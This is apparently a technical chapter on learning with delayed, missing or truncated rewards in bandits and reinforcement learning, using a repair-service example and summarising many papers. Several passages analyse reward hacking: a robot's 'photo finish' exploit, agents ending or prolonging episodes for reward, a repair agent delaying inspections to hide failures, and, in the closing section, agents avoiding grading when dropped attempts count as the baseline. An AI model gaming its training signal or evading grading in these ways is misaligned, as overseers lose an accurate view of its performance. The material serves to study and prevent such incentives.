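Two algorithms that perform about equally well without delay can perform very differently when rewards are delayed. An upper-confidence-bound (UCB) learner scores each arm by its average reward so far plus a margin for uncertainty, which shrinks as more of the arm's rewards arrive. It always plays the arm with the highest score. With a fixed delay of d rounds, it may play an inferior arm d times before the first low reward arrives and reduces that arm's score. It may then do the same with the next inferior arm.

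Lancewicki and colleagues constructed a bandit in which this happens. One arm always gives a reward of 1, and the others give 1 half the time. The learner tries each arm once, and many of the inferior arms happen to give 1 on that trial. The learner then plays a constant fraction of the K arms about d times each, so the delay adds regret proportional to Kd.

Successive elimination avoids this by playing all the remaining arms in rotation and dropping an arm once its confidence interval lies entirely below another's. The rotation makes the waiting times for different arms overlap. With a delay of 200 rounds, collecting 50 rewards from each of 20 arms takes 20 × 50 + 200 = 1,200 rounds, while waiting for each arm separately could take 20 × (50 + 200) = 5,000. The delay adds regret of order d, regardless of the number of arms. In a simulation with 20 arms, UCB did better without delay, but successive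 elimination overtook it at a delay of about 200 rounds.

#### Quantiles and averages

Very late rewards can make the average delay very long without making learning much harder. Suppose half of an arm's rewards arrive within 10 rounds and the other half take 100,000. The average delay is about 50,000 rounds, but if delays are unrelated to outcomes, the early half is a fair sample, and a learner can rely on it alone by playing the arm about twice as many times.

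Lancewicki and colleagues' bound for successive elimination reflects this. Let d(q) be the q-quantile of the delay, the number of rounds within which a fraction q of the rewards arrive. Leaving out constants, the regret is at most

(regret without delay)/q + d(q)

for whichever q makes this smallest, and the algorithm does not need to know q. With q = 1/2, the delay term is the median, which is never more than twice the mean and can be far less. The bound remains useful even if the slower half of the rewards never arrive and the mean delay is infinite.

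Successive elimination can still be slow if rewards from the best arm rarely arrive, since comparing two arms requires data on both. A phased version does better in this case because it keeps playing each arm until it has received enough rewards from it, so the extra plays go to the best arm. This removes the dependence on the best arm's delay.

### Pooled and pending rewards

So far, the learner has known which arm earned each reward. *Bandits with Delayed, Aggregated Anonymous Feedback* (Pike-Burke, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) considers a learner that sees only the sum of the rewards arriving in each round. An advertiser, for example, may know its daily sales without knowing which advertisement led to each sale.

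This can reverse a comparison even when every cost eventually arrives. Suppose the repair service alternates weekly between quick and careful fixes, handles the same number of jobs each week, and receives the cost of a failure exactly one week after the job. If it credits each week's total to the method used that week, quick fixes appear to earn 1 per job. Careful fixes appear to earn 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6 per job, because the costs of the previous week's quick fixes are counted against them.

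Longer stretches reduce the error. If the service uses each method for ten weeks at a time, only one week in ten includes the other method's delayed penalties. The averages are then −0.08 for quick fixes and 0.48 for careful ones, which is the correct order.

Pike-Burke and colleagues' algorithm follows the same principle. In each phase, it plays each remaining arm in one long stretch, drops the arms whose average rewards lag behind the best by more than a set tolerance, and halves the tolerance. It then plays one surviving arm for a "bridge period" and discards the rewards that arrive during it, so that late rewards from one phase do not distort the next. If delays have a known mean and a known, moderate upper limit, the regret is of order √(KT log K) plus K times the mean delay, which is about as good as Joulani and colleagues' guarantee for labelled rewards. The algorithm requires the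 mean delay, or a bound on it, to set the length of the stretches, and the analysis assumes that delays follow the same distribution for every arm.

In other cases, an event that has not happened yet looks the same as one that never will. An online shop learns when a customer buys, but it is never told when a customer decides not to. Manegueu and colleagues study this case, in which every pending reward shows up as 0. As with logs that record missing rewards as zeros, the best advertisement can then look worse than an inferior one if its customers take longer to buy.

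The paper's algorithm, PatientBandits, adds an allowance for missing purchases to each arm's upper confidence bound. It assumes that at most a fraction m^(−α) of purchases take longer than m rounds. If α is at least 1/2, worst-case regret grows at the usual rate of √T. If α is smaller, it grows as T^(1−α), and the paper proves that no algorithm can improve on this rate. At α = 0.2 and a million rounds, T^(1−α) is about 63,000, compared with 1,000 for √T. The algorithm must be given a suitable α because it generally cannot learn one from the data without losing some of the guarantee.

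Counting pending events as 0 makes an arm look worse if the late events are gains, like purchases, and better if they are harms, like the failures in the repair example.

### Delays that depend on the outcome

Suppose the service receives records of successful repairs immediately and records of failed ones d jobs later. During its first d consecutive quick fixes, it has records only of successes, and the average is 1. After n fixes, with n above d, it has the failures from the first n − d, so the share of failures it has recorded is (n − d)/n. The quick fix looks better than the careful one until that share reaches about 26%, the threshold for missing failure records, at n = 1.35d. If the service records the payment immediately and only the penalty is late, the threshold is one third and the quick fix looks better until n = 1.5d.

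The bias fades if the service keeps running, because the number of outstanding failures levels off while completed jobs accumulate. It does lasting damage if training ends early or if the algorithm makes an irreversible decision, as successive elimination does when it discards an arm. Lancewicki and colleagues simulated three arms, delaying the best arm's successes and the other arms' failures by 5,000 rounds. Standard successive elimination discarded the best arm, and its regret then grew in proportion to the number of rounds. UCB also favoured the inferior arms early on and never made up the loss.

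#### Widened confidence intervals

Their remedy, Optimistic-Pessimistic Successive Elimination (OPSE), widens each arm's confidence interval to allow for whatever the missing rewards might be. It applies the worst-case bounds for missing rewards at every step, and the bounds tighten as reports come in. With all rewards between 0 and 1, the algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Play each remaining arm once and collect any rewards that arrive.
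2. For each arm, let m be the number of plays, n the number of rewards received and S their sum. Calculate a pessimistic average, S/m, which counts every missing reward as 0, and an optimistic one, (S + m − n)/m, which counts every missing reward as 1.
3. Subtract √(2 ln T/m) from the pessimistic average and add it to the optimistic one, to allow for chance variation.
4. Drop any arm whose upper limit is below another arm's lower limit.

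To apply this to the repair example, we can add 3 to each reward and divide by 4, so that a failed quick fix earns 0 and a successful one earns 1. The quick fix then averages 0.7 and the careful fix 0.9, a gap of 0.2. If the service handles a million jobs, failures arrive 27,000 jobs late, and we replace random outcomes with their averages, standard successive elimination drops the careful fix after about 13,300 uses of each method, just before the first failures arrive. It loses about 790,000 over the whole run, in the original units. OPSE never drops the careful fix, because the quick fix's pessimistic average stays at 0.7. The quick fix's optimistic average falls from 1 as failures arrive, and OPSE drops the quick fix after about 29,000 uses of each method, having lost about 23,000.

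Lancewicki and colleagues proved that OPSE's regret is at most of order

(regret without delay) + log K × d(1 − Δmin/4),

where Δmin is the smallest gap between the best arm and any other, and d(·) is the larger of the relevant delay quantiles across the arms. This quantile appears because missing rewards widen each interval by the share that is missing. Once no more than a quarter of the gap is missing from each of two arms, the missing rewards can account for at most half the gap between them, and enough data will settle the rest.

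In the repair example, the gap is 0.2, so the bound uses the 95% quantile of the delay. That quantile is d, because 30% of quick fixes report d jobs late. If the same share of reports were late for reasons unrelated to the outcome, the learner could rely on the 70% of reports that arrive on time. The 70% quantile is 0, so the delay would only increase the number of jobs needed by a constant factor.

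#### Why some waiting is unavoidable

No algorithm can do much better without an early sign of how the missing cases will turn out. Lancewicki and colleagues prove this with two bandits that produce the same early data. In both, the first arm succeeds half the time. The second arm succeeds 40% of the time in one bandit and 60% in the other. In both, 20% of the second arm's reports arrive d rounds late. These late reports are all failures in the 40% bandit and all successes in the 60% bandit. The prompt reports are evenly split between successes and failures in both, so for d rounds the learner cannot tell whether the second arm is worse or better than the first.

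This argument shows that with a gap of Δ (0.1 here), regret must be at least ½Δ × d(1 − 2Δ) in one of the two bandits. The upper bound for OPSE nearly matches this, but it uses a somewhat higher quantile and lacks the factor Δ.

The two kinds of delay still differ in their effects when arms share features, which lets a reward from one arm provide information about others. *Near-Optimal Stochastic Linear Bandits with Delay* (2026) finds that delays unrelated to the loss do no more harm as the number of features grows. If delays depend on the loss, the shared features limit how much a learner can do with partial feedback.

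### When the best arm never reports

OPSE needs reports from the best arm as well as the others. If customers never report on careful fixes, the pessimistic average for careful fixes stays at 0, so the service can never drop the quick fix and keeps using each method for half its jobs. Lancewicki and colleagues asked whether an algorithm could depend only on the delay of the slowest inferior arm, rather than on the sum of all the inferior arms' delays.

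*Regret without Optimal-Arm Feedback under Reward-Dependent Delays* (Han, 2026) gives such an algorithm, called Balanced Historical Optimism. It computes an upper bound for each arm by counting every missing reward as 1 and adding a margin for chance, and it keeps the lowest bound the arm has had. It then plays the least-played arm among those whose bounds are close to the highest. An arm whose rewards never arrive keeps its high bound and continues to be played, which does no harm if it is the best arm. The bounds of worse arms fall as their low rewards arrive.

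For any c below 1, the delay term in Han's regret bound depends on the largest delay quantile at level 1 − cΔᵢ among the inferior arms, multiplied by squared logarithms and by 1/(1 − c). With c = 1/4, the level is the same as in OPSE's bound, but the bound no longer depends on the best arm's delay. At c = 1, no algorithm can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than the number of rounds, because the share of rewards that never arrive can be as large as the gap, and the missing rewards could make either arm the better one.

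Han also shows that hidden successes do not matter, because the algorithm already counts them as successes, so only unreported shortfalls affect its choice. In the repair example, the algorithm can tolerate the permanent loss of just under two thirds of the quick fix's failures. If more are lost, the quick fix's average, with missing results counted as successes, exceeds 0.9 and the algorithm settles on the wrong method. The guarantee therefore holds when feedback about the best option is missing, but it does not protect against hidden harms from an inferior one.

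Han tested the algorithm on choosing among four programs that classify handwritten digits. In one simulation, every error was reported immediately, but correct answers by the two best programs were confirmed only 5% of the time or not at all. At the 5% rate, the best program appears to be right 66% of the time, when it is actually right about 97.5% of the time. Over 65,536 rounds, the algorithm had 19% of the regret of choosing evenly among the programs, while a UCB learner that averaged only the returned rewards had between 133% and 168%. When the returned averages were eventually accurate, the UCB learner did much better than Han's algorithm, with 6% to 15% over 16,384 rounds against about 40%. Han's algorithm explores more to protect against selective reporting, and this extra exploration is wasted if the reports are fair.

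### When the delay is the cost

Sometimes the delay is what the learner wants to minimise, such as the time a data packet takes to cross a network. Schlisselberg, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Delay as Payoff in MAB*, point out that the learner in this setting gains information by waiting. If a packet has been travelling for 50 rounds, the learner already knows that its delay will be at least 50 rounds.

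Suppose a packet always takes 10 rounds to return by one route and 1,000 by another. A learner that tries both can see after about 10 rounds that the first route is faster, because only that packet has returned. Schlisselberg and colleagues prove that the extra regret in such problems is of the order of the smallest expected delay of any arm, up to logarithmic factors, whereas the general bound for outcome-dependent delays can be as large as the longest possible delay.

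The algorithm that achieves this sets a limit on acceptable cost and drops every arm whose cost provably exceeds it. If no arms remain, it doubles the limit and starts again. The restarts are important because they let the algorithm recover after dropping the best arm. For a natural class of elimination algorithms that almost never drop the best arm, the paper proves a worse lower bound, the square root of the product of the smallest expected delay and the longest possible delay.

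Waiting is less informative when longer delays are better, as when a website wants visitors to stay on a page. If the best two pages keep visitors for exactly 900 and 1,000 seconds, the learner can't tell them apart during the first 900 seconds. The extra regret is therefore on the order of the second-largest expected delay.

In the repair example, if the machine stayed out of service until the repair was finished, each extra hour would count against the method, so the feedback would reflect how slow the repair was. A late failure is harder to learn from because the machine appears to work until then.

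### Problems with changing states

The basic result for delays unrelated to the outcome carries over to problems in which actions change the state. *Learning Adversarial Markov Decision Processes with Delayed Feedback* (Lancewicki, Rosenberg and Mansour, 2020) gave the first regret bounds for this setting. Over N episodes with a total delay of D, regret is of order √(N + D) if the learner sees the costs of all actions, or if it sees only the costs of its own actions and those costs are stochastic. If it sees only the costs of its own actions and those costs are adversarial, the paper's bound was of order (N + D)^(2/3).

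*Introducing Feedback Delays to Non-Delayed Adversarial MDPs* (Kulkarni, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) improved that last bound. With S states and A actions, its algorithm has regret of order √(SAN) + √D, ignoring logarithms and factors that depend on episode length. This matches the best possible dependence on S, A, N and D. If every episode's costs arrive d episodes late, D is dN and the delay adds about √(d/N) regret per episode, which shrinks towards zero as training continues.

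Kulkarni and colleagues add delays on purpose. To evaluate a policy, their algorithm needs an estimate of how often the policy reaches each state and takes each action there. It computes this estimate from later episodes, after correcting for changes in the policy, and treats it as late feedback. The added delay harms performance no more, in order of magnitude, than the estimation error the algorithm would face anyway.

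These guarantees assume that an adversary fixes the delay of each episode before learning starts. The delay may be long and irregular, but it doesn't depend on what the agent does in that episode, so feedback on a quick fix cannot take longer to arrive than feedback on a careful one. The bandit models of outcome-dependent delay allow each arm to have its own relationship between reward and delay, but they still assume that this relationship stays fixed and that each round's reward and delay are independent of earlier choices. Neither kind of guarantee covers an agent whose actions can lengthen later delays.

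A repair agent might have that power if it also scheduled the inspections that reveal failures. Suppose it delays them so that a failed quick fix on the nth job is discovered 3n jobs later. Every failure is reported eventually, but at any time only about a quarter of those so far are on record. The careful fix starts to look better only when 26% are on record, so a service that used only quick fixes would never see that it was better. OPSE would keep using the careful fix, but it could not drop the quick one, because with three quarters of the failures outstanding, the quick fix's optimistic average is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.925, which is above the careful fix's 0.9. The service would go on using each method for half its jobs, at an average loss of 0.4 per job.

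## Harms that fall after the time limit or are discounted away

A learner receives a late reward only if it arrives before the episode ends. Suppose the repair service trains its agent on episodes of 15 steps, each starting with a repair, and any quick fix that fails does so at step 20. Every quick fix then earns 1 and every careful fix earns 0.6, however many episodes the agent completes. Discounting has a milder effect because the failure still counts, but with less weight.

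A limit of T steps keeps the first T terms of the return and drops the rest. This is a mistake only if the task continues past step T.

### The value of the last state

Many algorithms do not wait for the whole return. They learn a value function v(s), which estimates the expected return from state s onwards, and they update it after every step. If the agent moves from s to s′ and receives a reward r, the update moves v(s) towards a target:

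- after an ordinary step, r + γv(s′)
- at termination, r
- at truncation, r + γv(s′).

Bootstrapping means using one estimate to improve another. When an episode is truncated, the estimated value of its last state replaces the rewards that would have followed.

If an agent earns a reward of 1 at every step of a task that never ends, and γ is 0.99, the correct value is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. If the software records each time-out as a termination, the target is 1 at the cut-off and about 100 everywhere else, although the agent's situation is the same. In a task with only one state, the estimate settles at about 91 with a limit of 1,000 steps and about 34 with a limit of 50. The opposite mistake is to bootstrap after a real ending. A robot that has fallen over then gets the estimated value of a fallen state, and no data correct that estimate because no recorded step starts from that state.

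*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls the distinction between time limits and true endings the most consequential implementation detail in reinforcement learning. Bootstrapping at time limits but not at true endings is now standard practice for algorithms that reuse old data, according to *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

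Recording a time-out as an ending can bias an estimate in either direction, as can counting a pending reward as 0. *Offline Policy Evaluation for Manipulation Policies via Discounted Liveness Formulation* (2026) describes a downward bias in robotics, which occurs when evaluators treat a robot that ran out of time as one that would never have finished. In the repair example, the bias is upward.

### Tasks with a real deadline

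Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2018) studied both kinds of task in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*. They argue that if the deadline is real, the agent needs to observe how much time is left, because the same position can be worth a lot with ten steps to go and nothing with one.

Their simplest example is the Last Moment problem. The agent can stay where it is for no reward or jump to another state for a reward of 1, but it can never leave that state and gets a reward of -1 at every later step. The best plan is to jump on the last step. If the agent cannot observe the time, the best it can do is never jump.

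In a second task, a small grid has a goal worth 50 in one corner and a goal worth 20 in the opposite corner. Each move costs 1, and the episode ends after three steps. An agent that observed the time learned to go to the nearest goal when it could reach it and to stay put otherwise. An agent that did not observe the time always set off for the nearest goal, even when it was too far away to reach in time, because its value estimates mixed cases with enough time and cases without.

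Pardo and colleagues also tested proximal policy optimization (PPO), a policy gradient algorithm, on 19 simulated control tasks. Adding the remaining time to the agent's observations significantly improved performance and stability. The difference was largest without discounting, when standard PPO often failed badly.

One of the tasks was Hopper, in which a one-legged robot earns reward for moving forward. With a limit of 300 steps, the time-aware agent learned to hop efficiently and then throw itself forward just before the end, in what the paper calls a "photo finish". The robot falls after the cut-off, so the fall doesn't reduce its reward. This is the right policy if the 300 steps are a race, but it is reward hacking if the designers wanted a robot that keeps hopping. In that case, knowing the remaining time made the agent's hack more precise.

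### Tasks without a deadline

Designers often impose time limits only to make training more varied, since frequent restarts expose the agent to more situations. For these tasks, Pardo and colleagues recommend using the truncation target at every time-out, a method they call partial-episode bootstrapping. The agent does not observe the time, because time is not part of the task.

On the same grid, with three-step episodes, this agent learned to head for the goal worth 50 from everywhere, which is the best policy with unlimited time. On Hopper, an agent trained on episodes of only 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours. In a third task, the agent pushes a cube to a target, which then moves. Training episodes lasted 50 steps, usually enough for one target, and test episodes lasted 1,000. The bootstrapping agent reached far more targets than standard PPO.

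The correction also helped with experience replay, in which an algorithm stores old steps and learns from them repeatedly. Earlier work had found that a large store could badly slow learning. Pardo and colleagues reproduced this in a grid task with a 200-step limit, but found that the size of the store hardly mattered once the algorithm bootstrapped at time-outs. Without the correction, the store records time-outs as endings, and these records become misleading as the policy changes and episodes time out in different places.

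*Learning to Locomote* (Reda, Tao and van de Panne, 2020) reports significant improvements with a different algorithm, TD3. The gains were largest for Ant and HalfCheetah, two simulated robots whose episodes more often run to the time limit.

### Harms beyond every training episode

Bootstrapping replaces the missing rewards with an estimate that must be learned from data. In the repair example, suppose the state records the type of fix and the number of steps since the repair. If every episode runs from step 0 to step 15, the learner has targets for steps 0 to 14 but none for step 15, because no recorded transition starts there. If all the estimates start at zero, the estimate for step 15 stays at zero. The truncation target then gives the quick fix a value of 1, as the termination target would. A neural network would extrapolate from the earlier steps, but none of those contains a failure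 either.

Now suppose that some episodes start with machines repaired 10 steps ago. These run from step 10 to step 25 and include the failures, so the learner finds that a machine 15 steps after a quick fix is worth −1.2γ⁵. Bootstrapping carries this back to the episodes that start with a repair, where the quick fix is now worth

1 + γ¹⁵ × (−1.2γ⁵) = 1 − 1.2γ²⁰.

This is the correct discounted value, although no single episode contains both a repair and its failure. Pardo and colleagues note that bootstrapping requires reliable predictions, and they recommend randomising the starting states if short episodes cannot otherwise cover the whole task.

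The state also has to record which fix the machine received. Suppose it doesn't, and assume that half the repairs are quick and there is no discounting. The learner then estimates the same future penalty of 0.6 for every machine at step 15. The quick fix appears to be worth 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 and the careful fix 0.6 − 0.6 = 0. The failures are now in the data, but the learner attributes them equally to both fixes, so the quick fix still appears better by 0.4.

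### How much a time limit can hide

If no reward is larger than r_max in absolute value, the rewards from step T onwards can change the discounted return by at most

r_max × (γ^T + γ^(T+1) + …) = r_max × γ^T/(1 − γ).

In the repair example, r_max is 4, and the bound takes the following values.

| Discount factor | Limit of 15 steps | Limit of 100 steps | Limit of 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 8.2 | 0.001 | under 0.001 |
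| 0.99 | 344 | 146 | 0.017 |
| 0.999 | 3,940 | 3,619 | 1,471 |

The bound is reached only if every step after the time limit carries a penalty of 4. A quick fix leads to at most one failure, so with γ at 0.99 the 15-step limit leaves out an expected penalty of 1.2 × 0.99²⁰, or about 0.98. The bound is more useful for proving that a limit is long enough. If two policies' truncated returns differ by more than twice the bound, the rewards after the limit cannot reverse the policies' order. With γ at 0.99 and a limit of 1,000 steps, any difference above 0.035 is enough to guarantee that the order holds.

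Kernbach, Elsheikh and colleagues (2026), in *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization*, turn the bound around to find how far past the usual limit an episode must run to keep the error below a tolerance τ. The answer is

ln(τ(1 − γ)/r_max) / ln γ

extra steps. They use it when they first train the critic, so that even states near the usual limit have nearly complete returns. With r_max at 4 and a tolerance of 0.1, an episode needs 826 extra steps if γ is 0.99 and 10,592 if γ is 0.999.

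The small numbers in the table's first row don't rule out large late harms, because the bound covers only the discounted return. With γ at 0.9, discounting reduces a cost of 4 at step 100 to about 0.0001, leaving almost nothing for truncation to hide.

#### Random time limits

A fixed time limit hides all later rewards, but with a random limit, a reward at any step is sometimes observed. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods to (Almost) Locally Optimal Policies* (Zhang, Koppel and colleagues, 2019) uses random limits to estimate the discounted return over an infinite horizon from finite episodes without bias. The method draws each episode's length so that the episode reaches step t with probability γ^(t/2), and multiplies the reward at step t by γ^(t/2). The expected contribution of that reward is γ^(t/2) × γ^(t/2) = γ^t times its value, the correct discounted amount.

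This is inverse-propensity weighting again, because γ^(t/2) is the full weight γ^t divided by the chance of seeing the reward. With γ = 0.99, about 90% of episodes reach step 20 and the average length is about 200 steps.

Zhang and colleagues prove that the method gives unbiased estimates of the policy gradient if rewards are bounded and the policy changes smoothly with its parameters. With suitably shrinking step sizes, training then converges to a point where the gradient is zero, though this may not be the best policy. The proof also requires that each episode can run for its full randomly drawn length. If the simulator always stops at step 15, a failure at step 20 never appears in the data, and weighting cannot correct for its absence.

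### The discounting threshold

Without a time limit, the agent experiences the failure but discounts it. The quick fix is worth 1 − 1.2γ²⁰ and the careful fix 0.6, so the quick fix is worth more when γ is below about 0.947 (γ²⁰ < 1/3). The factor γ²⁰ plays the same role as p, the share of failure costs charged to the repair.

| Discount factor | Weight of a failure at step 20 | Value of quick fix | Option that looks better |
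|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.12 | 0.85 | quick |
| 0.94 | 0.29 | 0.65 | quick |
| 0.95 | 0.36 | 0.57 | careful |
| 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.02 | careful |
| 1 | 1 | −0.20 | careful |

The threshold rises with the delay. The agent chooses correctly if failures come within 109 steps when γ is 0.99, and within 1,098 steps when γ is 0.999. A discount factor that works in one simulation can therefore fail in another that divides the same day into shorter steps.

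A preference for the quick fix is not a mistake if the service really cares less about later costs. Often it does not. Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023), in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, point out that in some applications the discount factor is only a technical setting, chosen to make gradient estimates less erratic or to ensure that an algorithm converges. The discounted return is then a proxy. (Some designers also shorten the horizon on purpose, as a safeguard.)

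Grand-Clément and Petrik prove that every problem with finitely many states and actions has a discount factor threshold below 1, like the one in the repair example. Above it, any policy that is optimal for the discounted return stays optimal as γ approaches 1 and also has the highest possible long-run average reward. The proof compares policies in pairs. Each policy's value is a ratio of two polynomials in γ, so the values of two policies are either always equal or equal at only finitely many discount factors. Only finitely many policies need comparing, because in such problems some optimal policy always takes the same action in the same state. The ranking of these policies therefore stops changing above some discount factor below 1. In the repair example, the ranking changes only at 0.947.

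But the threshold can be extremely close to 1. *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026) cites examples in which 1/(1 − γ) at the threshold grows like 2^(n/3), where n is the number of states. With 60 states that is about a million, so γ would have to be around 0.999999. The repair problem is much easier, since 1/(1 − γ) at its threshold is only about 0.9 times the delay. Even so, the running time of standard algorithms grows with 1/(1 − γ), so raising γ to catch later harms requires more computation.

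### Agents that prolong or cut short their episodes

If the agent can influence when its episode ends, the zero value after termination gives it a reason to do so. *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State for Temporal-difference Learning with Mis-designed Reward* (2023) points out that zero is not neutral. Ending the episode looks better than continuing if all other rewards are negative, even when the ending is a failure, and looks worse if they are all positive, even when the ending is a success.

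Adding a constant to every reward can change the best policy when episodes vary in length. If the constant is 1, a policy that finishes in 5 steps gains 5 in total reward, while one that takes 10 steps gains 10. In a bandit, the same change leaves the ranking of the arms unchanged because every pull gains the same amount.

Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, found this bias in adversarial imitation learning, which trains an agent to copy an expert. A second network, the discriminator, estimates the probability D that an action came from the expert, and the agent gets a higher reward when D is higher. One common reward, −log(1 − D), is never negative, and another, log D, is never positive. With either one, the reward after the episode ends is zero.

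In the paper's example, an expert goes from state 1 to state 2 to a goal. The agent can instead go back from state 2 to state 1 and repeat the first step before finishing. With the positive reward and γ at 0.99, this detour lowers the agent's total discounted reward only if the reward for the first step is less than about 2% of the reward for the last one. The paper calculates that it is about 63%, so the agent gets more by taking the detour than by copying the expert.

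*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (Jena, Agrawal and Sycara, 2020) gives a more general version. Suppose the agent receives a reward of R for each expert action and zero for any other. On the last step, it can finish and collect R, or it can alternate forever between a wrong action and a right one, for a discounted return of γR/(1 − γ²). Looping has the higher return once γ exceeds 0.618, and at γ = 0.99 its return is about 50 times that of finishing.

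The bias can also make a method look better than it is. Kostrikov and colleagues replaced the discriminator with one that always gave a probability of 0.5, so the agent earned the same positive reward whatever it did. On Hopper, where an episode ends if the robot falls, the agent still reached about a third of the expert's score without learning anything from the expert. On tasks where a robot arm had to reach or push a block quickly, the positive reward failed completely, even with a trained discriminator and 600 human demonstrations.

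They fix this by learning the reward for having finished. They add an artificial final state, which the agent never leaves, to the expert's episodes and the agent's own. The discriminator scores this state like any other, so ending an episode earns a high reward if the expert ended its episodes too. With this change, the robot arm quickly learned to imitate the demonstrations.

The remedy is less reliable if an episode can end in several ways, because every ending leads to the same final state. Jena and colleagues tested it on a task where the agent must open a red door but opening any of four doors ends the episode. Their version succeeded 26% of the time, while a reward that can be positive or negative, log D − log(1 − D), succeeded 97% of the time and also did best on two other tasks with several endings. However, all five of their tasks reward finishing. Kostrikov and colleagues observed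 that this reward tends to be negative early in training, when the discriminator easily recognises the untrained agent, so agents learn to end their episodes early in tasks where they should survive.

The same problem occurs without imitation. Walking robots often get a bonus for each time step they stay upright. Reda and colleagues found that a bonus of 1 worked well for a simulated walker, but with a bonus of 5 the walker learned to balance without ever stepping forward. With no bonus, it tended to fall forward and did not learn to walk. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tasks, tests algorithms for bias towards long or short episodes using two tasks that are identical except that every time step earns 1 in one and −1 in the other.

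Designers can also use the zero reward after termination on purpose. *DeepMimic* (2018), which trains simulated characters to copy recorded movements, ends the episode when a character falls. Losing the reward from the remaining steps penalizes the fall, as long as that reward would have been positive.

A repair agent that could close its own jobs would have the opposite incentive. If closing a job terminates the episode, the agent avoids an expected penalty of 1.2 by closing it before step 20. Recording the closure as truncation would help only if the service followed up on some closed jobs, so that the value estimate could include their failures.

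### Moving rewards to the actions that caused them

Even when an episode includes the harm, a long delay can make it hard to learn from. Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) prove in *RUDDER* that the number of updates one-step bootstrapping needs can grow exponentially with the delay. Averaging complete returns avoids this growth, but each return also includes many rewards unrelated to the action in question.

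RUDDER moves each reward to the step that made it likely. A neural network with memory predicts the episode's total return at every step. The new reward for a step is the change in that prediction, and a correction at the end makes the new rewards add up to the original return. Suppose that in a 30-step repair episode, a quick fix earns 1 immediately but has a 30% chance of failing at step 20, which gives a reward of −4. RUDDER includes the expected loss of 1.2 in the immediate reward, which falls from 1 to −0.2. At step 20 the agent then gets −2.8 if the fix fails and 1.2 if it holds, which averages to zero.

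Since every episode keeps its total reward, every policy keeps its expected return and the best policy stays the same. Poor predictions from the network slow learning but don't change this. In the ideal case, a step's expected new reward is the difference between the values of consecutive actions. Later rewards then can't be predicted from the present action, so the learner can compare actions by averaging their immediate rewards.

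The guarantee applies to undiscounted returns in tasks that end, and the network trains only on completed episodes. In three artificial tasks, RUDDER learned faster than the alternatives at every delay tested. Across 52 Atari games, its final average score was higher than a PPO baseline's on 29 and lower on 23. Its gains were clearest on games with long delays. Arjona-Medina and colleagues warn that the network has trouble with very long sequences and can introduce spurious rewards. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) reviews later methods, such as fitting step rewards directly to the episode's total reward or spreading that total evenly over all the steps.

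Redistribution can remove the distortion from discounting. Once the expected penalty of 1.2 arrives at the same step as the quick fix, the careful fix looks better at any discount factor. Redistribution does not correct for truncation, whether the limit is on a robot's steps or on the length of a language model's response. If the repair episode stops at step 15, every quick fix has a return of 1, and RUDDER preserves that return and the mistaken ranking that follows from it.

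## What an agent learns when ungraded attempts are dropped from training

Some training attempts never get a grade, for example because a language model reaches its length limit before it answers, or because a coding agent sends a command that its software can't read. Engineers often leave these attempts out because nobody knows what they would have scored. In policy gradient training, leaving an attempt out has the same effect as giving it a middling score, so an agent can learn to avoid being graded when it would have scored lower.

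### A dropped attempt earns the baseline

Let τ be one attempt, R its reward and π(τ) the probability that the policy produces it. With a fixed baseline b, the attempt adds

(R − b) × ∇log π(τ)

to the update, where ∇log π(τ) is the change in the network's parameters that makes the attempt more likely.

A dropped attempt adds nothing. An attempt that earned exactly b would add nothing either, because R − b would be zero. Training therefore proceeds as though every dropped attempt had earned b, and on average the update increases

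(expected reward from graded attempts) + b × (probability of being dropped),

where the first term counts dropped attempts as zero and b stays fixed.

If a dropped attempt is worth b to the agent, the agent does better by having an attempt dropped whenever the expected score of an honest attempt is below b. Suppose success scores 1, failure scores 0 and b is 0.5. On a task where the agent has a 20% chance of success, an honest attempt has an expected score of 0.2, which is less than the 0.5 a dropped attempt is worth.

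No update directly reinforces the dropped attempts. One honest attempt in five succeeds and gets an update of +0.5, while the other four get −0.5, for an average of −0.3. Honest attempts therefore become less likely, and because probabilities must sum to one, attempts that avoid grading become more likely. If x is the share of attempts that avoid grading, the reward that training implicitly maximises is 0.2 + 0.3x, while the share of tasks solved is 0.2(1 − x). This is reward hacking, because as x rises from 0 to 1, the implicit reward rises from 0.2 to 0.5 while the share of tasks solved falls from 20% to zero.

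Scoring ungraded attempts as 0 reverses the preference, because an honest attempt is worth 0.2 on average. But the right score depends on the reward scale. If failure earns −1 instead of 0, an honest attempt at the same task is worth 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, and an agent would still do better by going ungraded and getting 0. In that case, an ungraded attempt has to score −1 as well.

#### Where the baseline comes from

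The incentive exists only if the agent has information about its chances that the baseline lacks. If the baseline were specific to each task, it would be 0.2 for the hard task above, and the agent would gain nothing on average by avoiding the grade. An agent that could tell halfway through that an attempt was going badly would still gain, unless the baseline also accounted for progress so far.

A baseline that averages over graded attempts can also make the problem worse as training goes on. Suppose the agent has an 80% chance of success on half the tasks and a 20% chance on the other half, so the baseline starts at 0.5. If the agent learns to avoid grading on all the hard tasks, the average graded reward rises to 0.8. An engineer who looked only at that average would see improvement, although the share of tasks solved has fallen from 50% to 40%. The baseline has also risen to 0.8, so the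 agent now benefits from avoiding the grade on any task where its chance of success is below 80%.

#### Attempts lost at random

If a server crash destroys some attempts at random, dropping them is usually sensible, since a penalty would only add noise. However, dropping attempts can skew training even when the average reward over the surviving attempts is correct. Suppose one method always earns 1 but the system loses 90% of its attempts, while another always earns 0.8 and loses none. For a policy gradient learner with a fixed baseline of 0.5, a dropped attempt has the same effect as one that earned 0.5. The better method's effective reward is therefore 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.55, so the learner favors the worse one. Inverse-propensity weighting corrects this if the loss rate is known.

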